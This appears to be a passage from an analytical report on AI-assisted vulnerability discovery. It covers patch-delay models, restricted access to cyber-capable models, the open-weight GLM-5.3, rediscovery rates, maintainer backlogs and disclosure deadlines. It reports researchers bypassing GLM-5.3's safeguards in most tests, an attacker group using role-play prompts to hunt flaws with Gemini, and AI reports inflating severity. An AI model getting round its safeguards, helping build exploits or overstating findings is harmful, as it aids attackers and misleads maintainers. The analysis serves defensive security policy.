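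Some products would fail this test even if the number of attackers grew very slowly. Shehada and Qian measured a median patch delay of 181 days for Pixel phones. If it took that long for half of all phones to get a fix, they would pass only if the number of attackers took more than six months to double.

Even that may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that very long delays are extremely rare. Yun and colleagues found that long delays in patching open-source flaws are much more common than the formula assumes. If delays in installing patches follow the same pattern, any lasting growth in the number of attackers makes the average unbounded. The machines slowest to install patches would then matter more than the average installation speed.

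### Adding the help that a patch gives attackers

In Cosandal and colleagues' model, attackers arrive at the same rate before and after the fix becomes public. But attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. After disclosure, attack volume rose by up to 100,000 times. This figure measures attacks rather than attackers, but even a much smaller increase would change which defence works best.

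Suppose λ0 rises by an amount *x* once the fix is public. This adds θ*x* ÷ [ρ(ρ − κ)] exploits per flaw. The table extends the worked example with ρ = 2 and compares two ways of improving the defence:

| Attackers' arrival rate after the fix | No improvement | Discovery twice as fast | Installation twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 10 times higher | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
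| 100 times higher | 5.60 | 5.18 | 1.20 |

If publication doesn't help attackers, defenders gain more from faster discovery. If it brings in 100 times as many attackers, finding flaws twice as fast prevents only 7% of exploits, while installing patches twice as fast prevents 79%. Much of the disagreement about AI discovery and AI exploitation is over which row of the table describes real software.

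Publication probably also changes λ. Attackers with a secret flaw have good reason not to share it, so before the fix they may attract fewer newcomers than they lose, which would make λ − θ negative. If so, discovery and patching pass the test at any speed, and the failure in Cosandal and colleagues' example disappears. After publication, anyone can copy the exploit, so λ may be large, and the outcome depends on how fast defenders install the patch. Slow discovery can still be harmful, since a single attacker can do serious damage with a secret flaw, but the explosive growth in the model is more likely to come from n-days than from zero-days.

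### What would have to be measured

None of these models can show who wins without real values for the rates. The most important ones are:

| Quantity | Symbol | What would help to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws created | γ | Dates of the code changes that introduced known flaws |
| Speed of defenders' discovery | δd | Time from a flaw's creation to its report |
| Attackers' own discovery | λ0 before the fix | Zero-day attacks, and how often separate searchers find the same flaw |
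| Repair capacity | μ | Dates when maintainers received and fixed each report |
| Speed of installation | ρ | Update records from individual machines, including the slowest |
| Help from publication | Rise in λ0 after the fix | Attacks before and after a fix, and the time needed to build an exploit |
| Growth in attackers | λ − θ | Number of separate attackers using a flaw each week |

Repair capacity is among the easier quantities to measure. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) estimates it from the dates on which an organisation discovered and patched its flaws. Installation is harder to measure because public records mostly cover only what vendors do. For example, the data in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* show when vendors fixed flaws, but not when or whether users installed the fixes.

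The growth in attackers may be the hardest to measure, because decoy servers record attempts rather than people. The 209,000 attempts that GreyNoise counted against the PHP flaws could have come from a few groups with good automation or from hundreds of separate attackers, and λ − θ would differ greatly between the two cases.

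## Who can search for flaws at scale, and whether they find the same ones

How quickly attackers discover flaws on their own depends partly on which AI models they can run. AI developers have tried to slow attackers by giving the strongest models to defenders first. This works only if attackers have nothing as good in the meantime and the flaws defenders fix include the ones attackers would have used.

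### Who gets the restricted models

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to organisations in Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of model use. Its search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so the full $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size, far more than most attackers could afford.

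The US government soon influenced who else got access. In May 2026, The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reported that the Trump administration had blocked an expansion of access and that no EU government had the model. The government also ordered access to the later Mythos 5 cut off, and Anthropic restored it in June for roughly 100 vetted US organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

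On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals. Members now get its strongest models with fewer safeguards, in three tiers that Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Operators of critical infrastructure of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reported flaws | Finding and confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
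| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, but not ransomware or physical damage |
| Specialized Access | Verified organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The fewest blocks, after a review that involves the US government |

Anthropic tested the tiers on simulated multi-stage attacks. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts, while Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34.

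Daybreak is OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing. OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register to use their models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Google joined Glasswing as a launch partner, and its own agent, Big Sleep, searches open-source code directly, so a maintainer can benefit without applying for access to a model. Anthropic now does something similar, offering free periodic scans to any open-source project that signs up (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

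These schemes still leave some defenders out. A self-employed penetration tester can't join the Red Team tier, and a newcomer with no reported flaws may not qualify for Defense Access. Members must also let Anthropic keep their data to watch for misuse, although it plans an option without data retention. The Chinese developer Z.ai has used such gaps to argue for open release. Baptista and Chen report that the company says open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

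The companies that Murphy and Stone worry about most, those with old software and few security staff, probably lose little by being left out. They mainly run software that other people wrote, so they need to install the updates rather than search for flaws themselves.

### How long the lead lasts

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor lasted about a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported a British government test of whether models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Like Anthropic, OpenAI can control who uses its models. Defenders lose more of their head start when a comparable open-weight model appears, because nobody can restrict or monitor its use.

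The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding which older closed model performs about as well as a new open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at 70 short security tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on these tasks. On a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

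AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and a model may stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

AISI warned that it could not tell from its results whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's large jump. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 had largely repeated it. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and released its weights two weeks later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) described Glasswing as a head start over attackers with similar models and added that "those models have now arrived."

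The size of the remaining lead depends on the test. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, compares Anthropic's figures with CAISI's, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own:

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 |
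| Taking control of 100 open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview, 6% |
| ExploitBench, partial credit, best of three attempts | CAISI | 61.1% | Best US model, 100% |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | Best US model, 44.4% |
| CyberGym, finding flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5, 83.8% |

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own April model, while CAISI compared it with the best US model available in September. So attackers can now download roughly what Glasswing's partners had in the spring, but defenders with access to newer models are ahead again, by about four months according to CAISI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a cheap open competitor is dangerous, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far.

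By this measure, the first head start lasted about 143 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August. Some partners had a few more weeks because they were using the model before the announcement. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, so the open-weight model arrived earlier than that estimate suggested.

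That head start was long enough to find flaws in Firefox, fix them and deliver the fixes to users, but it was too short for many other products. Linux fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones, and installing one patch on the hospital scanner in the Larkspur example would have taken more than three times as long as the head start.

### Finding flaws has spread faster than exploiting them

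The open-weight model GLM-5.3 matches the best restricted models on the CyberGym benchmark but is well behind the newest ones on the two exploitation benchmarks. Open-weight models seem to have caught up first in discovery, which the common argument treats as mainly defensive.

CyberGym alone is weak evidence for this. It uses known flaws, and all the leading models score around 84%, so it may no longer distinguish between them. But GLM-5.3 can also find new flaws. Vonk describes a test in which an Anthropic researcher ran it on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws in the JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that read files from the visitor's computer. Z.ai has also published a list of 2,436 flaws it says it found in 269 open-source projects.

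Other testers have confirmed that the model is a large step up:

- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers that test.
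- At Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, reported that it compromised six recent Firefox releases using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. This took about $1,000 of computing.

Price is not much of a barrier to attackers. AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. GLM-5.3 is too large to run on a laptop, but attackers can rent hardware that can run it.

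Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse harmful requests, but Fasano and colleagues got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the method. The same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

Being able to download a capable model doesn't mean that attackers are using it to do serious damage. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by 6 October. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but the weights had been out for less than six weeks, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own machines.

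### What an unreleased model can do

The strongest searchers are the AI developers themselves, which have models that even their vetted partners can't use. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an internal research model had built from flaws it found:

- running code on a computer through Chrome after one click
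- a one-click attack on Apple's Safari browser
- getting past the Android lock screen
- crashing Windows remotely
- running code on a Linux machine remotely, with no action by its user

The Chrome attack combined four flaws and ran code outside the browser's sandbox (TECH+, *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発*, 2026). Anthropic's earlier Firefox tests had removed the sandbox, so this attack is much closer to what a real intruder would need, although Anthropic built it in a laboratory.

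This result also makes the head start harder to measure. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one might match these attacks between late February and late May 2027. But AISI measured the gap from one public release to another, and this model has no release date. Anthropic may have had it for months. Anthropic's lead helps other defenders only if it searches their code or gives them access before a rival model appears.

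Even with a very strong model, a defender can't search everything. In six months, Anthropic found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software, but its staff could check only about 6,000. An attacker with the same list could work on only the few candidates that looked most useful.

### The first criminal zero-day built with AI

Attackers have already started searching with AI. In May 2026, Google's threat analysts reported the first zero-day exploit that they believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool. A criminal group planned to use it against many targets at once.

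Google inferred that an AI model was involved mainly from the way the script was written. According to The Next Web, the script contained an invented severity score, comments like those in a tutorial, and tidy, textbook-like formatting. A criminal has no obvious reason to include a severity score in an attack tool, but language models often add such things when asked for security code.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google had "high confidence" that AI did both. The type of flaw gives some support to this view. The developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the rule the code was meant to enforce. A fuzzer would probably miss this because nothing crashes, but a language model or a careful human reviewer can notice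 the contradiction by reading the code.

The attack probably failed because Google learned of the flaw before the group used it, and the software's maker then released a patch. The exploit defeated only the second step of the login, so the attackers presumably still needed a valid password for each target. It is therefore uncertain how much damage Google prevented.

The same Google report described government-backed groups using AI for similar work. A China-linked group told Google's Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in the software of TP-Link devices. A North Korean group did n-day work, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test proofs of concept. Google could see how the first group used Gemini because it runs the model. It would have been much less likely to notice a group that ran GLM-5.3 on rented hardware.

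### Why it matters whether searchers find the same flaws

Fixing a flaw hurts an attacker only if the attacker had already found it or would have found it later. How much a defender's search weakens attackers therefore depends on how often two parties independently find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery.

Suppose a program has 200 flaws. Current models find 50 of them easy and 150 hard. A defender fixes 45 of the easy flaws and 5 of the hard ones, and an attacker secretly holds ten zero-days in the same program. The attacker's expected loss depends on which ten they are:

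| The attacker's ten flaws | Expected number that the defender fixes |
|---|---|
| A random sample of all 200 | 2.5 |
| Eight easy, two hard | 7.3 |
| All hard | 0.3 |

The defender does the same work each time, but that work removes most of the attacker's stock of flaws in one case and almost none of it in another. An attacker who searches with a public model is probably like the one in the middle row. A government agency whose experts have collected flaws for years may be closer to the one in the last row.

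A high rediscovery rate also makes delay riskier for defenders. If attackers are likely to find the same flaw, fixing it is valuable but leaving it in a queue for 90 days is dangerous, whereas the delay matters little if nobody else would find the flaw for a decade.

AI could raise the rate because many people now point the same few models at the same popular programs. But two people who use the same model won't necessarily find the same flaws, since its results vary from run to run. Anthropic ran its model on OpenBSD 1,000 times, at an average cost of up to $20 a run. If each run has a small, independent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that a searcher finds it at least once is:

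| Chance per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defender has found a flaw of the first kind, an attacker who spends $2,000 on the same model has about a 10% chance of finding it too, and one who spends $20,000 has a 63% chance. An attacker whose model is a tenth as likely to succeed on each run can get the same odds by running it ten times as often, which costs no more if each run costs a tenth as much. This doesn't work for flaws the weaker model can't find at all.

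### Estimates from before AI

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery and got very different answers. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at RAND had data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had held between 2002 and 2016. They checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public. For a typical stock of such flaws, about 5.7% became public within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days.

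In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris collected records of more than 4,300 flaws that people had reported to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and looked for flaws that a second person had reported independently. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were independently reported again within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

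If a defender reported 100 flaws and waited 90 days before publishing them, the RAND figure suggests that outsiders would expose fewer than one of them in that time, while the Android figure suggests that someone else would report about 20.

Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of flaws studied. The private group in the RAND study kept flaws that were good enough to exploit, and may have found many of them where few others looked. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in popular products, where companies pay for reports and many people search with similar tools. The RAND study is the better guide to how quickly an experienced attacker loses a secret stock of flaws, and the Herr study is the better guide to how often ordinary searchers find the same ones.

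Both methods miss any rediscovery that the second finder keeps secret. Duplicate reports also mostly stop once a flaw is fixed, so a quick fix can hide that someone else was about to find it.

### Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck compared two versions of it in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The version from 8 September 2026 marked two findings as duplicates, and the version from 2 November marked about 1,650 (Garrity's text gives 1,654 and his table 1,670), nearly eight times as many as it marked fixed.

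Garrity warned in September that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaws first. The new figures fit that warning, but they don't show that rediscovery suddenly became hundreds of times more common. Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches, so it may have recorded several months of duplicates at once. Some duplicates could also be flaws that Anthropic's own models reported twice.

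The rate of duplicates is also hard to work out. The duplicates are 4.4% of the 37,966 findings in the ledger, but Anthropic can usually recognise a duplicate only after checking the finding or reporting it to a maintainer, and it hasn't done that for most of the findings. If all the duplicates were among the 7,349 findings it has made public, the share would be about 23%. The 4.4% figure is near RAND's yearly estimate, and 23% is slightly above the estimate from Herr and colleagues. We can't choose between the two figures without knowing how many findings Anthropic compared with other people's reports.

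Even an accurate rate would mostly describe defenders, because it counts flaws that someone else reported or fixed, and attackers don't report what they find. Attackers may also search different software, such as the login systems of corporate networks, while Anthropic's ledger covers open-source projects. And a flaw that has stayed in an attacker's stock for years is probably harder to find than the average flaw in the ledger, because other searchers have so far missed it.

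If defenders with different models often find the same flaws, an attacker with GLM-5.3 will probably find some of them too, which is a reason to fix reported flaws quickly. But we can't infer much from this overlap about how many older, secret flaws those fixes eliminate.

Google's cases don't settle the question either. The Next Web credits Big Sleep with finding the flaw that the criminal group planned to use in May. If Big Sleep had no tip, it independently found the same flaw as the attackers and kept them from using it. But Google also had the group's script and could have learned of the flaw from that. In the 2025 SQLite case, Google's analysts had also seen signs of an attack before Big Sleep identified the flaw.

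A better test would compare the zero-days that investigators catch in real attacks with the flaws defenders had already found privately. Anthropic has made this possible for some flaws by publishing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a description of each flaw. A hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but Anthropic can later publish the description to prove that it was written before the hash was published. Frequent matches would be direct evidence that attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If matches were very rare, defensive searches would be missing most of the flaws attackers hold.

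## Whether maintainers can fix what is found before it is disclosed

If several searchers are likely to find the same flaw, reporting it helps users only if the maintainers release a fix before an attacker finds it. The open-source project curl, which a lot of infrastructure depends on to transfer data over the internet, shows how much work that takes. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), described how a team of seven experienced maintainers handled each report. One of them usually replied within an hour. Several then checked the claim, which took hours to days, and dismissed most reports at this stage. If the flaw was real, they agreed on a severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch, partly to make sure they had understood the problem.

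At that time curl received three or four reports a week. For several days in October 2026 it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At that rate, curl would receive almost 600 reports in two months, a total that had previously taken more than six years to reach.

AI has made some of this work much cheaper, but not all of it:

| Step | What AI can do | What still takes a person |
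|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Produce candidates by the thousand | Very little |
| Confirming it | Supply a crash or a working exploit as proof | Flaws that produce no such signal |
| Judging it | Suggest a severity, often too high | Knowing how people are supposed to use the software |
| Patching it | Draft a fix | Checking that the fix is right and breaks nothing |
| Releasing the fix | Run tests | Deciding what goes into which version, and publishing it |

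A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick used to need 30 minutes to an hour to understand a security report before starting on the repair, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). At that speed, 45 reports would take 23 to 45 hours. The CVE catalogue had gained 88,601 entries by 29 October 2026, 125% more than by the same date in 2025. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, notes that a large share of them concern open-source projects, where mostly unpaid volunteers do the work.

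### What the Glasswing figures count

Anthropic's public dashboard is the most detailed record of what happens to AI-discovered flaws after the search. It covers open-source software only. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic gave these totals for the previous twelve months:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
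| Reported to maintainers after an outside check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| All reports, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

VulnCheck used the same update for its critique, but it took its count of fixes from the ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries and marked 217 of them as fixed. The two sources give very different success rates:

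| Calculation | Share fixed | What the second number includes |
|---|---|---|
| 217 of 37,966 | 0.6% | Everything the models suspected, most of it unchecked |
| 217 of 7,349 | 3.0% | Every finding with a hash in the ledger |
| 629 of 5,087 | 12.4% | Findings that Anthropic or its partners reported to a maintainer |

The 0.6% figure is very weak evidence about maintainers, because 87% of the candidates had never reached one. The 3.0% figure has a similar problem. VulnCheck describes the 7,349 findings as "made public", but Anthropic publishes a hash before it tells the maintainer, and does not name the affected project until the disclosure window closes. Many entries therefore contain nothing an outsider could act on.

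The 12.4% figure is the best measure of how maintainers have responded, though it mixes old reports with new ones. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The share had doubled by November, even though more than two thirds of the reports were less than six months old.

Over those 164 days, maintainers patched about three flaws a day, while Anthropic's models found about 90 candidate flaws a day. At that rate of patching, the other 4,458 findings that maintainers have already received would take almost four years to fix. The work will probably take less time than that, because some of the findings are false positives or bugs that maintainers will decide not to fix.

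### The dispute over the record

VulnCheck called the ledger's 217 fixes a "staggering failure" and said that maintainers had fixed only 15 more flaws since September. Over the same period, Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had pointed out in September that the two counts disagreed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, explains that the 217 are the part of the 629 that the ledger marks as fixed.

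The ledger leaves out two thirds of the fixes Anthropic counts, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic doesn't explain the omission, but it may be because the company holds back details for weeks after a patch. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also objected in June to Anthropic withholding the details, and found it weird that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws.

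Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The ledger's 1,650 or so duplicates therefore don't measure how often outsiders rediscover a flaw, although VulnCheck also took them as a sign that outsiders had found the flaws first. Garrity's September post has better evidence that delay matters, because maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

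Anthropic's 94.2% "true positive" rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have checked. Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, so the rate may be lower among the unchecked ones. The rate also counts bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers decline to fix. It is good evidence that the models rarely report bugs that don't exist, but it doesn't show how many of the real ones deserve a maintainer's time.

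The critics have a stronger case on severity. Of the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If only five or six of every ten reports marked urgent are urgent, maintainers have to read all ten carefully to find out which.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so both have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers.

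### What the dashboard leaves out

The dashboard doesn't show what Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own products. Cornelißen says companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may patch such flaws quietly. These fixes could easily outnumber the visible ones. In a single Firefox release, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview, more than the ledger lists as fixed across all open-source projects.

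Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). It isn't clear how many of these a model found or how serious they were. But a company fixing its own systems doesn't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report, so AI discovery has plausibly helped companies more than the open-source record suggests.

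A flaw counts as "patched" once maintainers have produced a fix, but Anthropic notes that this doesn't guarantee that many users have installed it.

### Two queues

Anthropic says independent human review is what limits how many flaws it can report. It pays six outside firms to reproduce each issue, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write the report, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

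The totals suggest that review is only one of the limits. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or known bugs, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many real bugs that they haven't yet had the capacity to report. eWeek reports that some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down. If Anthropic doubled its number of reviewers, its own queue would shrink, but many of the findings would then wait with the maintainers.

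The average project has received only seven or eight Glasswing reports. Most teams could probably manage that many if nobody else were searching, but other companies, bounty hunters and people with a subscription to a good model also send reports. Stenberg (2026) assumes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that someone else would have found curl's latest batch of bugs if Anthropic hadn't.

### Sending reports without a human check

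On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects that opt in a free scan and a bundle of reports straight from the model. Anthropic doesn't review these reports first, so they don't wait in its review queue. Each report explains a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and some include a proposed fix. Later scans check for flaws in new code and for any that earlier scans missed. Maintainers can specify which inputs might come from an attacker, how to rate severity and what kind of patches they want.

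*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic had penetration testers check 97 findings from 48 projects that an early version of the scans had rated high or critical. The testers judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that early AI reports had been "appalling", but Anthropic's, including the raw ones, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". Arapov particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them right away. Anthropic cites a message on a Linux kernel mailing list as an example of AI reports improving from slop to high quality.

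Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For a volunteer who is months behind, it would only lengthen the backlog. The service therefore helps most where maintainers already have time to spare, and does little for small libraries like Larkspur.

### What curl made of 45 reports

curl joined OSS Scanner and on 5 November received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg filed them as public issues over several days, to soften the effect on the team. When VulnCheck wrote about them on 9 November, 34 were public. The maintainers had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had nine still to assess.

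By 18 November the maintainers had a verdict on all 45 reports. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were "just bugs". Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. It flagged correct code and proposed a change that would have introduced the flaw it described. The maintainers had earlier accepted six of the first 34 as vulnerabilities, so they had apparently changed their minds about at least one.

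This result supports both sides of the argument about Glasswing. The scanner found a real defect in 41 of 45 cases (91%), close to Anthropic's 94.2%. But curl counted only 11% as vulnerabilities, a lower share than in the other reports it received in 2026. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

The 11% looks worse than it is, for two reasons. curl had recently tightened its criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted more of the findings a year earlier. Anthropic had also rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium, so it never claimed that they were dangerous. The penetration testers' much better result came from findings that the model rated high or critical, which probably provide most of the value for defenders.

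Stenberg also complained that the reports were far too long, even for simple problems, and that human reports "still easily outperform" them in that respect. Another complaint was that most of the bugs were theoretical, meaning no user had ever run into them. This objection is weaker for security bugs than for ordinary ones, because attackers deliberately create conditions that normal users never meet. Still, Stenberg thinks curl should reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

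Within thirteen days of the email, curl's maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real defects. But few projects have a team as experienced, and Stenberg wrote in October that curl's key maintainers felt overloaded and close to their limit.

### Do AI-written patches help?

Many of the reports to curl came with a proposed patch. Some were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix.

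Other people had also begun sending curl far more code changes made with AI. Stenberg doesn't mind AI-made changes if they are good, but he found the quality uneven and suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agent had written. In October curl cut the number of changes a contributor may have waiting for review to two. A patch saves a maintainer time only if reviewing it is quicker than writing one, and often it isn't when nobody can explain how the patch works.

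Reports that a person has checked seem to do better. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. A Microsoft model did the first scan, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each problem and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

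By 15 November the projects had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, according to 商傳媒. That is 56%, compared with 12.4% for Glasswing. The comparison somewhat favors the pilot, because all six projects had received money from a GitHub security fund, which may have given them more time for repairs than most, and they knew the reports were coming from the company that hosts their code. Cornelißen reports a similar result from his own small scanning project, which checked each of 120 findings before reporting it. Maintainers of the 15 affected projects have fixed 80% of the findings.

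The checking took about two days per project. That comes to about an hour per report if one person did the work, or closer to seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. At $175 an hour, the expert rate used in the earlier cost example, checking a report would cost between about $170 and $1,200. Checking the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent out without an outside check would cost between about $550,000 and $3.8 million. A large AI company could afford this, though finding enough qualified people may be harder.

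TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security. The grants support work to patch widely used projects, automate scanning and patching, and develop designs that rule out whole classes of attack. The credits presumably pay for model use, which is already the cheap part of the work. They would help most if spent on patches that maintainers could approve with little effort. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects in the GitHub pilot, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

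### Fixed but not released

Of the 55 flaws fixed in the GitHub pilot, only 14 had fixes in an official release by mid-November. The other 41 fixes did not yet protect people who install official releases. If those fixes were visible in public repositories, attackers could already use them to learn about the flaws before these users could install a patched version.

Some fixes never reach the version that people use. Projects often develop new code on a main branch while users stay on older releases, so someone has to copy each security fix back to those releases, which is called backporting. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses research into missing backports. They were once very hard to find and are now very easy to find, for attackers as well as maintainers.

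Glasswing's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have fixed it, whether or not they have copied the fix to every older version still in use. Its count of patched flaws can therefore include some that remain in those older versions.

### Shorter disclosure windows

In November 2026 Anthropic decided to shorten its disclosure windows sharply. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, compares the old and new limits, which apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027:

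| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait before calling in an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

In 2021, Google's Project Zero adopted a policy of giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the fix before publishing details. OpenAI's June 2025 policy for reporting flaws to other organisations set no fixed deadline. OpenAI expected AI to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. Anthropic also expects AI to find more bugs but has decided to give maintainers less time.

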